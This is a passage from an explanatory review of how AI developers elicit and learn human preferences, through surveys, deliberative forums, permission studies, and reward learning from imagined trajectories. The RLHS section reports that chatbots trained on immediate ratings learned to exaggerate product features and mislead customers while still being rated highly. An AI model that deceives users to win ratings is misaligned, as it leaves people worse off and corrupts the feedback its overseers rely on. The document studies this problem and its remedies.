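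New considerations can improve an answer or change its direction, so the researchers compared the later judgments of people the model had interviewed with those of people who had written their own instructions. They found no sign of a shift. This evidence is reassuring but limited, because the groups were small and comparing them can miss individual changes that cancel out. If the interview had made ten people stricter about theft and ten others more lenient, the overall pattern might have looked the same.

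A language model with a slant can influence the opinions people report. In 2023, Maurice Jakesch and colleagues had about 1,500 people write a short post on whether social media is good for society, and gave some of them a writing assistant set up to favour one side. Its suggestions affected both what people wrote and the opinions they gave in a survey afterwards. An assistant that proposes sentences is more intrusive than an interviewer that asks questions, but an interviewer still chooses which considerations to mention and how to summarise the answers.

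Kanwal and Tran (2026) conclude in *Constructive Alignment* that developers should stop treating preferences as fixed targets. Since asking about a preference helps to form it, they want developers to measure and limit the influence of AI systems, and to judge that influence partly by whether people endorse the resulting values on reflection. But people may endorse a value because the system has persuaded them of it. In Wu's experiment, after all, many people defended chatbot replies they hadn't chosen. Reflection is a better safeguard if people do it later, away from the system that may have influenced them.

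Designers of the bill-paying agent could test for this by randomly assigning respondents to three groups. Two groups would talk to AI interviewers that cover the same facts, but one interviewer would raise fraud first and the other would raise medicine first. The third group would answer the plain question without an interview. A month later, someone who didn't know who had been in which group would ask everyone about the same invoice again. If the interviewed groups still differed according to which topic came first, the interviews would have steered people. If they agreed with each other but not with the third group, the interviews might have helped people think, or both interviewers might have steered them the same way.

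## Surveys and public consultations about how AI should behave

A careful interview takes hours, so companies and researchers who want the public's views on an AI system usually ask many people short questions. Some of the best-known surveys are about self-driving cars, and researchers ran them when hardly anyone had ridden in one.

### Cars that sacrifice their passengers

*The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, 2015) reports six online surveys of US residents, who earned 25 cents each. The surveys described a car that must either kill pedestrians or swerve and kill its own passenger. In the first survey, 76% of 182 people said that sacrificing one passenger was more moral than killing ten pedestrians. In the second, approval of the sacrifice averaged 23% when it would save one pedestrian, and rose with the number of lives saved.

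People were much less keen to own such a car. In another survey, 259 people who imagined riding with someone else, such as a family member, still rated the sacrifice as moral on average. But on a scale up to 100, their median likelihood of buying a car that would make that sacrifice was 19, compared with 50 for a car that always protects its passengers. A law requiring self-driving cars to minimise deaths wouldn't solve the problem. Among 393 people in the last survey, the median likelihood of buying a self-driving car was 21 with such a law and 59 without it. Bonnefon and colleagues worry that the law could delay a technology that prevents accidents, and so cause more deaths than it avoids.

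In the fourth survey, people divided 100 points among several ways of programming a car. The car that kills its passenger to save ten people received a median of 50 points for morality, 50 as a car for others to have and 33 as a car to buy. The lower score for buying is not clear evidence of hypothetical bias, because all the answers were hypothetical and nobody could buy such a car. The morality question also asked what is right for everyone, while the buying question asked what respondents wanted for themselves. Economists call this a social dilemma, because everyone would be better off if all cars sacrificed a passenger to save more people, but each buyer is safer in a car that doesn't.

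When a preference query asks only which behaviour is better, respondents have to decide whether it means their own agent or everyone's. If every bill-paying agent held suspicious invoices, fraud would become less profitable and all families would benefit, but each family would have to deal with its own missed deliveries. A respondent could sensibly want other people's agents to hold such invoices and her own to pay them, so designers should specify whose agent they mean.

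Bonnefon and colleagues caution that their results describe opinion on a very new issue and may not last. Self-driving cars now operate in some American cities, as *Goodness behind a wheel* notes, so researchers can survey the same people before and after a ride. A ride might well make people more willing to buy a self-driving car. But it would show them how the car brakes and changes lanes, and almost certainly not how it chooses between victims, so they would still be judging sacrifice without having seen it.

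### Forty million choices about who should die

Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan also helped build the Moral Machine, a website that showed visitors pictures of a self-driving car with failed brakes and had them choose which of two groups the car should kill. The groups differed in features such as number, age, sex, social status and whether they were crossing legally. In 2018, Edmond Awad and colleagues reported the results of about 40 million of these choices. The strongest preferences were for sparing humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old.

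A sample this large leaves little random error, but the visitors were volunteers and may differ from everyone else. Many also didn't finish. *Normative uncertainty and societal preferences* started with 1.3 million respondents from 233 countries and territories, but kept only 51,122 after removing anyone who had skipped one of the 13 dilemmas or gone through them more than once.

The form of the question caused a larger dispute. In 2020, Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray gave people a third option, that the car should treat both groups equally. Most people chose it when the groups differed in personal features such as age, sex or social status.

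A forced choice can hide a majority that favors equal treatment. Suppose 80% of people want a self-driving car to ignore age and 20% want it to spare the young. If the survey offers only two options and everyone who wants equality picks at random, 60% of the answers will spare the young. A reward model trained on those answers would learn a mild preference that 80% of people reject. The answers also wouldn't distinguish people who firmly oppose ranking lives by age from people who have no opinion, since both groups would pick at random.

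Random picking probably isn't the whole explanation, because 60% is a weak majority and the Moral Machine found a strong preference for the young. People who think a car should ignore age may still save the child if forced to choose. In that case the forced choice shows how they break a tie, while the three-way question shows what rule they want. The rule seems the better guide for a car, since its designers can have it brake and stay in its lane regardless of anyone's age. Similarly, if a form offers only "pay" and "hold", people who want the agent to phone the supplier on its old number can't say so.

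Other critics object to using the answers at all. *Machine Ethics* argues that ethics doesn't consist of copying the majority, and repeats the complaint that engineers should work on preventing deaths instead of choosing who dies. The first objection would hold even if the survey had measured opinion perfectly. The second resembles Armstrong's advice to avoid situations where people's preferences are unclear, but good engineering can't prevent every crash. Some researchers would combine the public's intuitions with expert judgment, and *How does the method change what we measure?* treats studies of traffic dilemmas as a contribution to the debate rather than as rules for programming cars.

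### Ranking a chatbot's replies

Surveys about chatbots can show people the behaviour they are asked to judge. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a consultation on the Model Spec, the document in which the company sets out how its models should behave. About 1,000 people in 19 countries took part, but they didn't read the document. Each person ranked four possible replies to each of 5 to 20 prompts, on subjects where people might reasonably disagree, and explained the rankings. OpenAI had generated three of the four replies to cover a range of opinions. Participants therefore didn't have to imagine what a cautious or a blunt reply would look like, though they were judging replies to someone else's question.

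OpenAI then had one of its models rank the same replies by applying the Model Spec. People agreed with the model about 80% of the time. They disagreed most about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. If the 80% is a share of pairs of replies, random rankings would have agreed 50% of the time. OpenAI notes that the ranking model had already been trained on human preferences, so some of the agreement may come from that training and not from the Model Spec.

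High agreement doesn't show that people held their views firmly. OpenAI admits that participants had too little time to deliberate and didn't weigh one principle against another. Someone might approve of erotic writing without considering children's safety. OpenAI used the rankings and explanations to draft changes to the Model Spec and adopted some of those changes, but it didn't ask participants whether the drafts matched what they meant. A person can like one reply and dislike the rule that someone else infers from it. For example, a respondent who wants the agent to hold one particular invoice may not want it to hold every invoice with new bank details.

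### A weekend of discussion

Deliberative Polling is meant to give people time to consider the issues, which ordinary surveys don't. Organisers survey a sample of the public, give them balanced briefing materials, let them discuss the issues in small groups and question experts, and then survey them again. In October 2023, Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab and the technology company Meta ran such a forum on chatbots. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) reports that 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States spent a weekend considering 38 proposals. A control group of 1,108 people only answered the two surveys.

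One proposal was that chatbots should use people's past conversations to improve the service even if users don't know about it. In the US, the share of participants in favour fell from 44% to 34%. Average ratings, on a scale up to 10, fell in all four countries. The control group's change, which happened without any discussion, equals the participants' total change minus their extra change.

| Country | Change among participants | Extra change compared with controls | Implied change among controls |
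|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | −1.06 | −1.15 | +0.09 |
| Germany | −0.91 | −0.46 (not significant) | −0.45 |
| Spain | −0.70 | −0.49 | −0.21 |
| United States | −0.97 | −0.60 | −0.37 |

In Germany, the fall among people who only answered the surveys was about half as large as the fall among those who took part in the discussion. They may have followed the news, or the first survey may have made them think about privacy. Without a control group, researchers would have attributed the whole change to discussion.

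Most opinions changed little. Chang and colleagues compared participants with controls on 36 questions in each of four countries. Of these 144 comparisons, 30 showed a significant difference, while chance alone would produce about seven. The largest difference was 1.15 points. Chang and colleagues argue that the opinions that didn't change also deserve attention, because people kept them after hearing the counterarguments. This is a fair point, although participants had little time to consider each of the 38 proposals in one weekend.

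The forum also reduced the number of people without an answer. In Germany, the share of participants who said they didn't know whether chatbots meant for amusement should favour edgy replies over inoffensive ones fell from 19.2% to 5.3% over the weekend. The share who agreed rose by 5.4 points, the share who disagreed by 1.1 and the share in the middle by 7.5. Some of those in the middle had presumably weighed both sides and found them balanced, but others may still have had no opinion and felt awkward admitting it after two days of discussion.

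Two features of the forum make the comparison with the control group less reliable. Only 39% of the people invited to the discussions took part, while 74% of the controls completed the second survey, so the participants were probably more interested in the subject. The share of American participants who had used a chatbot also rose, from 59.5% before the forum to 71.3% afterwards. People who had not used chatbots had generally been more cautious than those who had. The gap between the two groups narrowed, but the discussion, chatbot use or both could have caused the change.

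Later forums covered AI agents. In October 2024, around 900 people in India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey discussed how much an agent should do unprompted. Stanford CDDRL's *Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI* reports that fewer of them thought proactive agents were intrusive after the discussions than before. They preferred to actively choose whether an agent remembers their past behaviour. In Turkey, the share who had used AI rose from nearly 70% to 84%.

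In November 2025, 503 people in the US and India took part in a forum that Stanford organised with Meta, Microsoft, PayPal and three other companies. According to Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI*, participants were happy for agents to do low-risk tasks. They were wary of medical and financial tasks, but open to them with safeguards, such as having to approve an action before the agent completes it. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* reports that people wanted agents to learn about their culture by asking them, rather than guessing from their location or language.

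*When AI Acts For You (Or As You)*, an ordinary survey of more than a thousand people by the Collective Intelligence Project, found a similar preference. Around eight in ten preferred an agent that asks first in high-stakes settings such as handling money, even if this makes it slower. Hardly any of them had yet let an AI handle their finances. Having an agent ask before it makes a payment therefore seems to be popular, but it is an easy choice for people who have never been interrupted by one.

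### What a change of mind can mean

People who change their minds at a forum may have learned something, followed their group, or had no opinion beforehand. The Stanford control groups can't show which of these happened, because they had neither the briefing nor the discussion.

A forum on the bill-paying agent could separate these explanations. Suppose 70% of 1,200 people say at first that the agent should hold the suspicious invoice. The designers then divide them at random into three equal groups. The first group only answers again, the second reads a briefing about fraud and missed medicine before answering, and the third reads the briefing and discusses it before answering. If support for holding the invoice is then 68%, 60% and 45%, the briefing lowered support by about 8 points and the discussion lowered it by about another 15.

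Those 15 points may not reflect conformity, since people also hear new arguments in a discussion. The designers can learn more by assigning people to small groups at random and giving every group the same list of arguments. If people mostly respond to the arguments, the groups should end up with similar levels of support. If they follow whoever speaks first, support might fall to 20% in one group and stay at 70% in another, much as Tufano's groups settled on different prices for the same drink. A private survey three months later would show whether people kept their new opinions after leaving the group.

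The designers need to ask everyone the same question twice before the forum begins to find out who had no opinion, because the average can stay the same while individuals switch sides. If the people who switched before the forum also account for most of the changes during it, the discussion mainly gave them a first opinion. That opinion may be worth more than the random answer it replaced, but the designers shouldn't describe it as a change from caution to trust.

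### Permissions people promise and permissions they give

Permissions are a good test of people's stated wishes, because an agent that asks before acting records what people allow. The wishes people state about permissions are already fairly detailed. For *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025), people imagined a future assistant and said which data it could use for which task. *PrivacySIM* (2026), which draws on the answers of 203 Americans, notes that people would share data such as their location with one app but not with another. Such answers are consistent if the purpose matters, but a blanket rule about location data would misrepresent them.

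Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, surveyed software practitioners who already used coding agents. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permissions, 62% said they would never give an agent access to sensitive data, and 56% said they would never give it full administrative control of a computer. But only 48% said they read permission requests carefully. 21% said they approved requests by default, and 34% said they had become less careful over time.

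Salerno and colleagues also cite a finding that users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 93% of its requests. Many requests are harmless, such as reading a file, so this doesn't prove that people break their own rules. But someone who approves requests without reading them can't enforce a rule that the agent must never take a certain action. Salerno and colleagues therefore warn against treating repeated approvals as stable preferences. If developers used these approvals as labels, a reward model could give high scores to actions that people approved only out of fatigue.

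The most direct comparison comes from *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), in which 113 Americans who didn't work in software supervised an agent through a simulated day. Participants first said whether an assistant should do various things automatically, only after asking, or never. The agent then attempted 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had requested, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass. One group approved or refused every action. For a second group, an AI model let some actions through and referred the rest to the participant, including all seven unrequested ones. A third group wrote rules in advance for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data.

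The third group wrote 140 rules, 114 of which were "ask". When the agent asked, this group approved unrequested actions far more often than the other groups did.

| Unrequested action | Decided on every action | AI referred some actions | Wrote own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy a $25 lounge pass | 32% | 39% | 61% |
| Read private messages | 35% | 43% | 74% |
| Post publicly about the trip | 21% | 30% | 48% |

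The last column covers only people whose rule was "ask", so it leaves out the strictest people. But the difference remains when automatic results are included, with 60% of unrequested actions going ahead in the group that wrote rules, compared with 40% in the group that decided on every action itself. Yan's study can't show why. People who had written rules may have felt that they had already taken precautions, or may have paid less attention because they expected the rules to protect them.

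People also approved actions they had earlier ruled out. In the group that wrote rules, participants received requests for 56 actions of a kind they had said "never" to before the day began, and they approved 24 (43%). This share is probably too high for "never" answers in general, because people who turned their "never" into a rule got no request. Their rules blocked 31 actions without a request. If people had also answered "never" to all 31 beforehand, they would have approved 24 of 87, or 28%.

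The wording accounts for some of these reversals. For instance, Yan had asked whether an assistant should buy an optional add-on "on its own". Someone can reject that and still agree to $12 travel insurance when the assistant asks, especially since the earlier question mentioned no price. Participants also risked nothing, because the money and messages were imaginary. Even so, the study gives designers good reason to doubt that "ask me" is a safe default. A respondent who chooses it leaves her preference unstated and puts off the decision until later, when she may be in a hurry.

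### Asking again after people have used the system

Surveys can show designers how widely opinions vary and which considerations people raise, even if not every answer is a firm preference. If eight in ten respondents want a payment agent to ask before paying and two don't, the designers know they need a setting that owners can change. If respondents often mention running out of medicine in their written reasons, the agent's alerts should include the number of tablets left.

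To learn what people want once an agent has paid their bills for a year, designers would have to follow the people they first surveyed, including those who stopped using the agent, and compare their original answers with the payments they later approved. A new survey of experienced users could miss people who dislike being interrupted, because they may have already quit.

They should also ask people about those approvals afterwards, since a hurried click may be no more reliable than the original answer. At the end of their simulated day, Yan's participants reviewed a list of the actions that had gone ahead and marked each as fine, unwanted or uncertain. A payment agent could send its owner a similar list every month, though knowing which invoices were fraudulent would affect her answers.

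## Experiments that train AI on judgments of imagined behaviour

An AI system that learns only by trial and error has to make harmful mistakes before it can learn to avoid them. A robot would have to drive off a cliff, and an agent that pays bills would have to pay fraudsters. Some researchers have therefore built systems that generate hypothetical situations and learn from a user's judgments of them before acting in the real world. Their experiments show how much a system can learn from good judgments of imagined behaviour, but few of the experiments test whether people's judgments are good.

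### Inventing the questions

Reddy and colleagues call their method reward query synthesis via trajectory optimization, or ReQueST. A trajectory is a sequence of states and actions, such as a car's positions and steering over a few seconds.

The system first takes random actions in its training environment, without any human labels. It records what happens and uses this data to learn a model of the environment, which predicts how episodes start and what each action leads to. The model can then generate trajectories that never happened and estimate how probable each one is.

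The system shows some of these imagined trajectories to a user, who labels every step as good, neutral or unsafe. Four neural networks learn to predict the labels, and the average of their predictions gives the reward for a step:

reward = p_good × R_good + p_neutral × R_neutral + p_unsafe × R_unsafe

Each p is the predicted probability of a label, and the designers choose the three R values beforehand. In one experiment, R was 1 for good, 0 for neutral and −10 for unsafe. A step with an 80% chance of being good and a 10% chance of being unsafe would then get a reward of 0.8 − 1 = −0.2, so the agent would do nothing instead. The system repeats the questions and the training until the reward model stabilises, and an agent starts to act on it only after that.

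Most random trajectories would teach the system little, so ReQueST searches for useful ones with four rules. The table applies them to the bill-paying agent.

| The system looks for steps that | Purpose | Possible question about bills |
|---|---|---|
| the four networks disagree about most | get answers likely to change the reward model | Should the agent pay a suspicious invoice for medicine? |
| have the highest predicted reward | catch bad behaviour that the reward model scores highly | Is it good to pay every bill within a second, without checking it? |
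| have the lowest predicted reward | collect more examples of unsafe behaviour | Is it unsafe to send all the family's savings to a stranger? |
| differ most from those already labelled | cover neglected cases | What should the agent do with a bill in a foreign currency? |

For each rule, the system generates the trajectory τ (tau) that maximises

J(τ) + λ log p(τ)

J(τ) is the trajectory's score under the rule, p(τ) is its probability according to the model of the environment, and λ (lambda), which is zero or greater, sets how much realism counts. Suppose an ordinary trajectory has J = 2 and log p = −10, and a strange one has J = 5 and log p = −40. At λ = 0, the strange one scores higher, 5 against 2. At λ = 0.2, the ordinary one scores higher, because J + λ log p is 0 for it and −3 for the strange one. If λ is too low, the system may query people about scenes that make no sense to anyone.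 If λ is too high, it queries them only about everyday events.

The best value of λ differed between tasks. An intermediate value worked best for recognising handwritten digits, and λ = 0 worked best for a simple navigation task. In a car-racing game, the system did best when it kept to trajectories that were possible under the model of the environment. Reddy and colleagues point out that users may find unrealistic racing clips hard to interpret. But no person interpreted clips in these experiments, so the results can't show how strange a clip can be before people stop understanding it.

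### A user who is never wrong

In the navigation task, an agent moves around a square that contains a goal and a trap. During training it starts in the corner far from the trap and almost never comes across it. In the test it starts in the opposite corner and has to get around the trap to reach the goal. Two comparison methods collected feedback only on places the agent had visited in training. They didn't learn to recognise any unsafe states, and their agents failed 75% of the time. ReQueST could collect feedback on any point in the square. Its reward model recognised all the unsafe states, and its agent never entered the trap.

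The second rule also corrected a mistake in the reward model before the agent was running. In the first examples, the agent moved up and to the right to reach the goal, and the model wrongly predicted that going even further in that direction would be better. ReQueST therefore generated points in the far corner, the user labelled them neutral, and the error disappeared.

Reddy and colleagues designed the task so that the comparison methods would struggle. When they tested the agents from the same starting point as in training, ReQueST did no better than the other methods and sometimes did worse. Asking people about imagined behaviour seems useful mainly when the system will face conditions that differ from its training, which is also when people have the least experience to draw on.

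The "user" was a program that knew the true rewards. It checked whether a point lay inside the trap, so it answered every question correctly. The result shows that ReQueST generates informative questions if someone can answer them correctly.

The researchers also gave the system some knowledge of the unfamiliar situations. For the navigation task, they wrote the model of the environment by hand. In the digits task, the system had to recognise the digits 0 to 4 after seeing only 5 to 9 in its training environment, but the model that generated its questions had been trained on all ten. A system can only ask about cases that its model can generate. If a family's payment records contain no fraud by someone who has taken over a supplier's phone number, the bill-paying agent may never ask about it.

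With real people, the first rule raises another difficulty. The networks' predictions may differ on a case because the networks have seen too few examples, or because people themselves don't know what they want. Reddy and colleagues suggest that users can stop answering once the remaining questions seem truly ambiguous. But a respondent who has never thought about suspicious invoices might not notice the ambiguity, and would label the case anyway.

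### Human labellers at the edge of a cliff

In *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments Using Human Feedback*, Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022) replaced the simulated user with paid contractors. Their agent collected apples in a three-dimensional arena, and in one version it could fall off the edge. Twenty contractors spent a total of 160 hours exploring the arena while trying not to fall, and the system learned its model of the environment from their recordings. Contractors spent only another 10 hours labelling short videos generated by the model, drawing a curve to show how well the agent was doing at each moment.

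Training this way led to 3 to 20 times fewer falls than ordinary trial and error, in which the agent fell more than 900 times before it learned to avoid the edge. The remaining falls were all accidents by contractors while they explored. When the researchers removed the recordings of those falls and collected new labels, the finished agent was about as safe as before, so it could learn to avoid falls without any recordings of them. But the ReQueST agent did worse at collecting apples, eating two of the three on average, while the ordinary agent ate all three.

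In another version, the ordinary agent's reward depended on the distance between two blocks, so it learned to push the blocks apart and mostly ignored the apples. The ReQueST agent got its reward from the model trained on people's curves, so it gained nothing by moving the blocks, and it was the only agent that could do the task.

The form of the labels also mattered. When contractors used three labels, much like those in the original experiments, the agent barely managed to eat one apple. Only about 10 of the first 500 videos showed the agent eating an apple, so the reward model had hardly any good examples. A curve contains more information because it rises as the agent approaches an apple.

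Rahtz and colleagues tested the quality of the labels only indirectly. The agent's success shows that the curves were good enough for this task. They also looked for curves that a reward model fitted badly, and corrected the ones with mistakes. They started building a set of carefully labelled videos to test the reward models, but gave up because it took too long. The reward models' accuracy on ordinary labels that had been set aside did not predict the agent's performance well.

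More importantly, the contractors were applying the researchers' preferences rather than their own. Their instructions were to draw 0 if no apple was in view, 2.5 if one was far away, 5 if it was close, 10 if it was very close, and −10 if the agent came too near the edge. Avoiding the edge always took priority. The contractors only had to judge distances, because the researchers had already decided how much an apple was worth compared with a fall.

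The instructions also required contractors to draw 0 when a video was too blurry to follow. A 0 could therefore mean "nothing good or bad is happening" or "I can't tell", and the reward model learned the same thing from both. Designers would make the same mistake if they recorded "I don't know" about an invoice as a tie between paying it and holding it.

### Redrawing the map

*Counterfactual Reasoning and Environment Design for Active Preference Learning* (Tung, Hayes and Roncone, 2025) presents CRED, a method that varies the surroundings as well as the behaviour being judged. CRED learns how much weight a person gives to each feature of a delivery robot's route, such as the amount of grass or gravel it crosses. From many possible sets of weights, it picks several that differ widely and works out the best route for each. The person then compares the two routes whose comparison should most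 reduce the uncertainty about the weights. CRED also redraws the map, for example by turning grass into gravel, to find comparisons that better separate the possible sets of weights. Designers of the bill-paying agent could similarly vary the number of tablets in the cupboard until two views of fraud led to different decisions.

The researchers tested CRED with 10 simulated users who had different weights. It learned on one imaginary landscape and then planned routes on three others. Its routes scored 0.7% below the best possible on average, compared with 4.4% for the best earlier method. On street maps, the shortfall fell from 0.33% to 0.01%, a large relative improvement that matters little in practice. In the imaginary landscapes, either half of the method alone (varied guesses without new maps, or new maps with a simpler way of choosing routes) did about as well as the earlier method.

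CRED assumes that a person's weights stay the same from one map to another. The simulated users' weights did because the researchers programmed them that way, but real people's might not. Someone may hardly mind gravel when every route crosses some, yet object to it when one route avoids it. The experiments on wording and on judging options side by side give good reason to expect such changes. To test this, researchers would have to ask the same people about invented maps and real ones, and check whether the same weights fit both sets of answers.

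### Telling respondents what to consider

An imagined scene can contain many details, and a respondent may pay attention to the wrong ones. Merker and colleagues address this by telling respondents which feature to focus on. Their robot first learns from demonstrations, in which a teacher typically handles some features carefully and neglects others. The robot keeps what it learned about the carefully handled features, discards what it seemed to learn about the neglected ones, and asks questions about those. Each question comes with a note, for instance that the robot is uncertain about its distance to a laptop and that the person should focus on that distance.

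In their user study, 12 people compared the movements of a simulated robot arm carrying a mug of coffee. Discarding the misleading lessons and adding the note each improved the reward the robot learned from 10 answers, and the two together worked best. The note also made the questions easier and reduced people's average workload rating from about 25 to 17 on a 100-point scale. But one participant wasn't sure how much priority to give the named feature, and another preferred to balance all the features.

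The simulations give those participants' view some support. When the demonstrations had neglected only one feature, the notes helped at first, but the learned reward became worse after more questions. Someone who thinks only about the laptop shows how she wants the arm to move around it, but not how much that matters to her compared with keeping the mug upright. Similarly, if a designer told respondents to focus on fraud, nearly all of them would say the agent should hold the suspicious invoice, but he still wouldn't know whether they dislike fraud more than a missed delivery.

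Merker and colleagues told participants the robot's four objectives, showed them three examples of good movements, and scored the learned reward against weights the researchers had chosen. The results therefore show how well people can pass on a goal they were given, but not whether the notes help people work out what they want.

Respondents also make assumptions about how capable the agent is. A road along a cliff may be the best route for an excellent driver but a terrible one for a clumsy driver. In *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025) showed one group a video of a self-driving car that obeyed the traffic laws, and another group a video of one that drifted across lanes and crashed. A third group saw neither. All three groups then compared pairs of clips in which the car drove legally, faster in one clip and more cautiously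 in the other.

Each group had 46 people after attention checks. Those who had seen the crash favoured cautious driving more than those who had seen the careful car. In random pairs with one person from each of these two groups, the person who had seen the crash would be the more cautious one 31 percentage points more often than the other person would. Dandekar and colleagues call this a small effect, and neither group differed significantly from the people who had seen no video. Dandekar and colleagues counted only answers that people gave with extreme confidence, so the effect on less confident answers is unknown.

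Dandekar and colleagues argue that respondents should take the agent's abilities into account, as long as they judge those abilities correctly. They tested this with simulated users and an agent that moved around a grid with a cliff. When half of the agent's moves were random, it scored −7.4 on average if the user knew this and −8.5 if the user assumed it made no errors. But when only 10% of its moves were random, the agent did better with a user who assumed that none were.

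A respondent who says the bill-paying agent should pay may be relying on its security check. If the developers later replace the check with a weaker one, her label will be out of date even though her views on fraud and medicine haven't changed. Designers can reduce this problem by stating the agent's error rates in the question.

In 2025, Stephane Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried to make people's answers fit the formulas that reward models use. One formula assumes that people judge a clip by adding up the rewards they see in it, and another assumes that they judge how good the agent's decisions were. The researchers showed people the quantities in a formula, trained them to follow it, or changed the wording of the question. All three methods brought answers significantly closer to the intended formula.

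The difference between the formulas matters when an agent gets lucky. Suppose it pays a suspicious invoice that turns out to be genuine. Most people will probably choose paying if designers ask which result was better, but some of them may choose holding if asked which decision was better. Training respondents can get them to answer the intended question, but it can't give them a preference they don't have. A respondent with no view about invoices could learn to apply a formula to numbers she has just made up, and her labels would still look consistent.

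### A car that drives like its owner

In a small driving-simulator experiment published by Chandrayee Basu and colleagues in 2017, participants drove themselves and later rode in simulated autonomous cars with different driving styles. They tended to prefer a more cautious style than their own, but also the style they believed was their own, because they thought they drove more cautiously than they did.

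If someone asked for a car that drives as she does and the designers copied her driving, she would probably get a more aggressive car than she wanted. Both her request and her behaviour could mislead the designers, since people may accept more risk as drivers than as passengers. Participants tried the driving styles in a simulator, so they could judge the ride itself. Their preferences also depended on the traffic situation, so a single ride wouldn't have been enough to learn them. Nobody could get hurt in the simulator, which may have made the aggressive styles more tolerable than they would be on a road.

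### Rating advice before and after the outcome

A passenger can judge a driving style during the ride, but someone who takes a chatbot's advice may not find out until later whether it was good. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, argue that ratings collected too early can teach a chatbot to mislead people. They distinguish two ways of valuing a conversation:

foresight value = sum over possible situations s of b(s) × U(s)

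hindsight value = sum over possible situations s of P(s) × U(s)

U(s) is the user's expected utility if s is the true situation. b(s) is the probability she gives to s after the conversation. P(s) is the probability of s according to a separate model of the world, which does not take into account what the chatbot said.

For example, a customer wants a television with 8K resolution. Buying one with 8K is worth 1 to her, buying one without it is worth −1, and buying nothing is worth 0. One television has a 20% chance of being 8K, so its hindsight value is 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6. If the chatbot tells her the truth, she buys nothing. If it persuades her that the chance is 90%, the foresight value is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, and she buys the television and gives the chatbot a high rating. Exaggeration changes b but not P, so training on foresight ratings, unlike training on hindsight ratings, rewards false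 optimism.

The model of the world can be wrong and still remove this incentive. If the model put the chance at 30%, the hindsight value would be too high, but the chatbot couldn't raise that value by exaggerating. Liang and colleagues also simulated the outcomes with a small chatbot's own model. The chatbot trained this way still left customers better off on average than if they had bought nothing.

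How far ahead should a hindsight rating look? Suppose each step into the future counts γ (gamma) times as much as the one before, where γ is less than 1. Liang and colleagues prove that N steps of hindsight get the difference in utility between two options right to within

γ^(N+1) × (r_max − r_min) / (1 − γ)

where r_max and r_min are the largest and smallest possible rewards in one step. If γ is 0.9 and rewards range from 0 to 1, the error is at most 1.1 after 20 steps and less than 0.05 after 50. The proof covers only what happens after the last step that the person sees. It assumes that she values everything before it correctly.

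To train the chatbots, the researchers had a large language model play the customer, simulate the outcomes and decide which of two conversations was more satisfactory. They collected 10,000 of these judgments each for advice on shopping, restaurants and online courses. Buying nothing scored 0, and buying a product that lacked the required feature scored −1. For any other purchase, the score was the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid. One shopping chatbot trained on immediate ratings had an average satisfaction rating of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but its customers' average score was −0.71. When it was trained on hindsight ratings instead, satisfaction was 0.41 and the score was 0.18.

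Liang and colleagues then recruited 200 people and assigned half to each of two of the shopping chatbots. Each participant received a requirement, such as 8K resolution, asked the chatbot about three products whose features were hidden, and decided whether to buy one. They then rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers next learned whether the product met the requirement, and everyone rated the service again. Buyers could also return the product, which the researchers counted as regret.

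| Average result | Chatbot trained on immediate ratings | Chatbot trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |
| Score for the purchase | −0.16 | 0.43 |

The first row is the most worrying for anyone who collects ratings at the end of a conversation, because people liked the two chatbots about equally even though one often misled customers. Hindsight training also helped outside shopping. On tests of whether a model makes up facts, average accuracy rose from 0.44 to 0.50 after hindsight training and fell slightly, to 0.43, after training on immediate ratings.

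Because the training labels came from a language model, Liang and colleagues checked them against people's judgments. Thirty people judged each of 10 scenarios, and the majority agreed with the language model every time. This is encouraging, but the sample of scenarios is small. A model that agreed with the majority only 80% of the time would still match it on all 10 about one time in nine.

### What a simulated outcome leaves out

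In the human study, the researchers told participants which feature they needed and then whether the imaginary product had it. The experiment therefore shows that hindsight can correct false beliefs about a product, but it doesn't test whether hindsight corrects people's mistakes about themselves. For example, a real customer might get the 8K television she wanted and discover that she can't see the extra detail from her sofa.

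A simulation could try to include such disappointments, but the model would have to predict feelings as well as facts. If it had learned about feelings mostly from what people expect to feel, it might reproduce their impact bias. A respondent might then read that she was still ashamed six months after paying a fraudster, and the simulated outcome she was judging would contain the same error people make when they predict their own feelings.

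Customers who rate a chatbot in hindsight can also be unaware that they had a better option. In one conversation that Liang and colleagues published, a customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks, which she needed. The chatbot trained on hindsight ratings told her that only the $950 model met her requirement, although a $770 model also had adjustable racks. She bought the $950 model and found that it had the racks she needed, so she had no reason to complain. The researchers attribute this failure to showing customers the outcome only for the product they chose. They also trained chatbots using a fuller version of hindsight, which reveals all the products.

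The bill-paying agent has the same problem when it holds an invoice, but in a simulation designers can show its owner the results of both paying and holding. They could do this for 20 suspicious invoices, so that a single lucky or unlucky case doesn't decide her answer. If 15% of such invoices are fraudulent, 3 of the 20 would be frauds. An agent that paid all 20 would lose the family's money three times, while one that held them all would delay up to 17 legitimate deliveries. The owner could compare both records before choosing a rule.

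To test whether this produces better labels, designers could train one agent on such answers and another on answers to the plain question. They would then give each agent to randomly chosen families with real bills and ask the families a year later whether they would keep the agent's rule.

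## What random and systematic errors do to a learned preference

Developers can reduce the effect of random error by collecting more labels, because it varies from answer to answer and averages out. More labels don't remove systematic error, which pushes answers in one direction. Adding one term to the Bradley-Terry formula shows how differently the two errors affect what an AI system learns.

### Noise and bias in one formula

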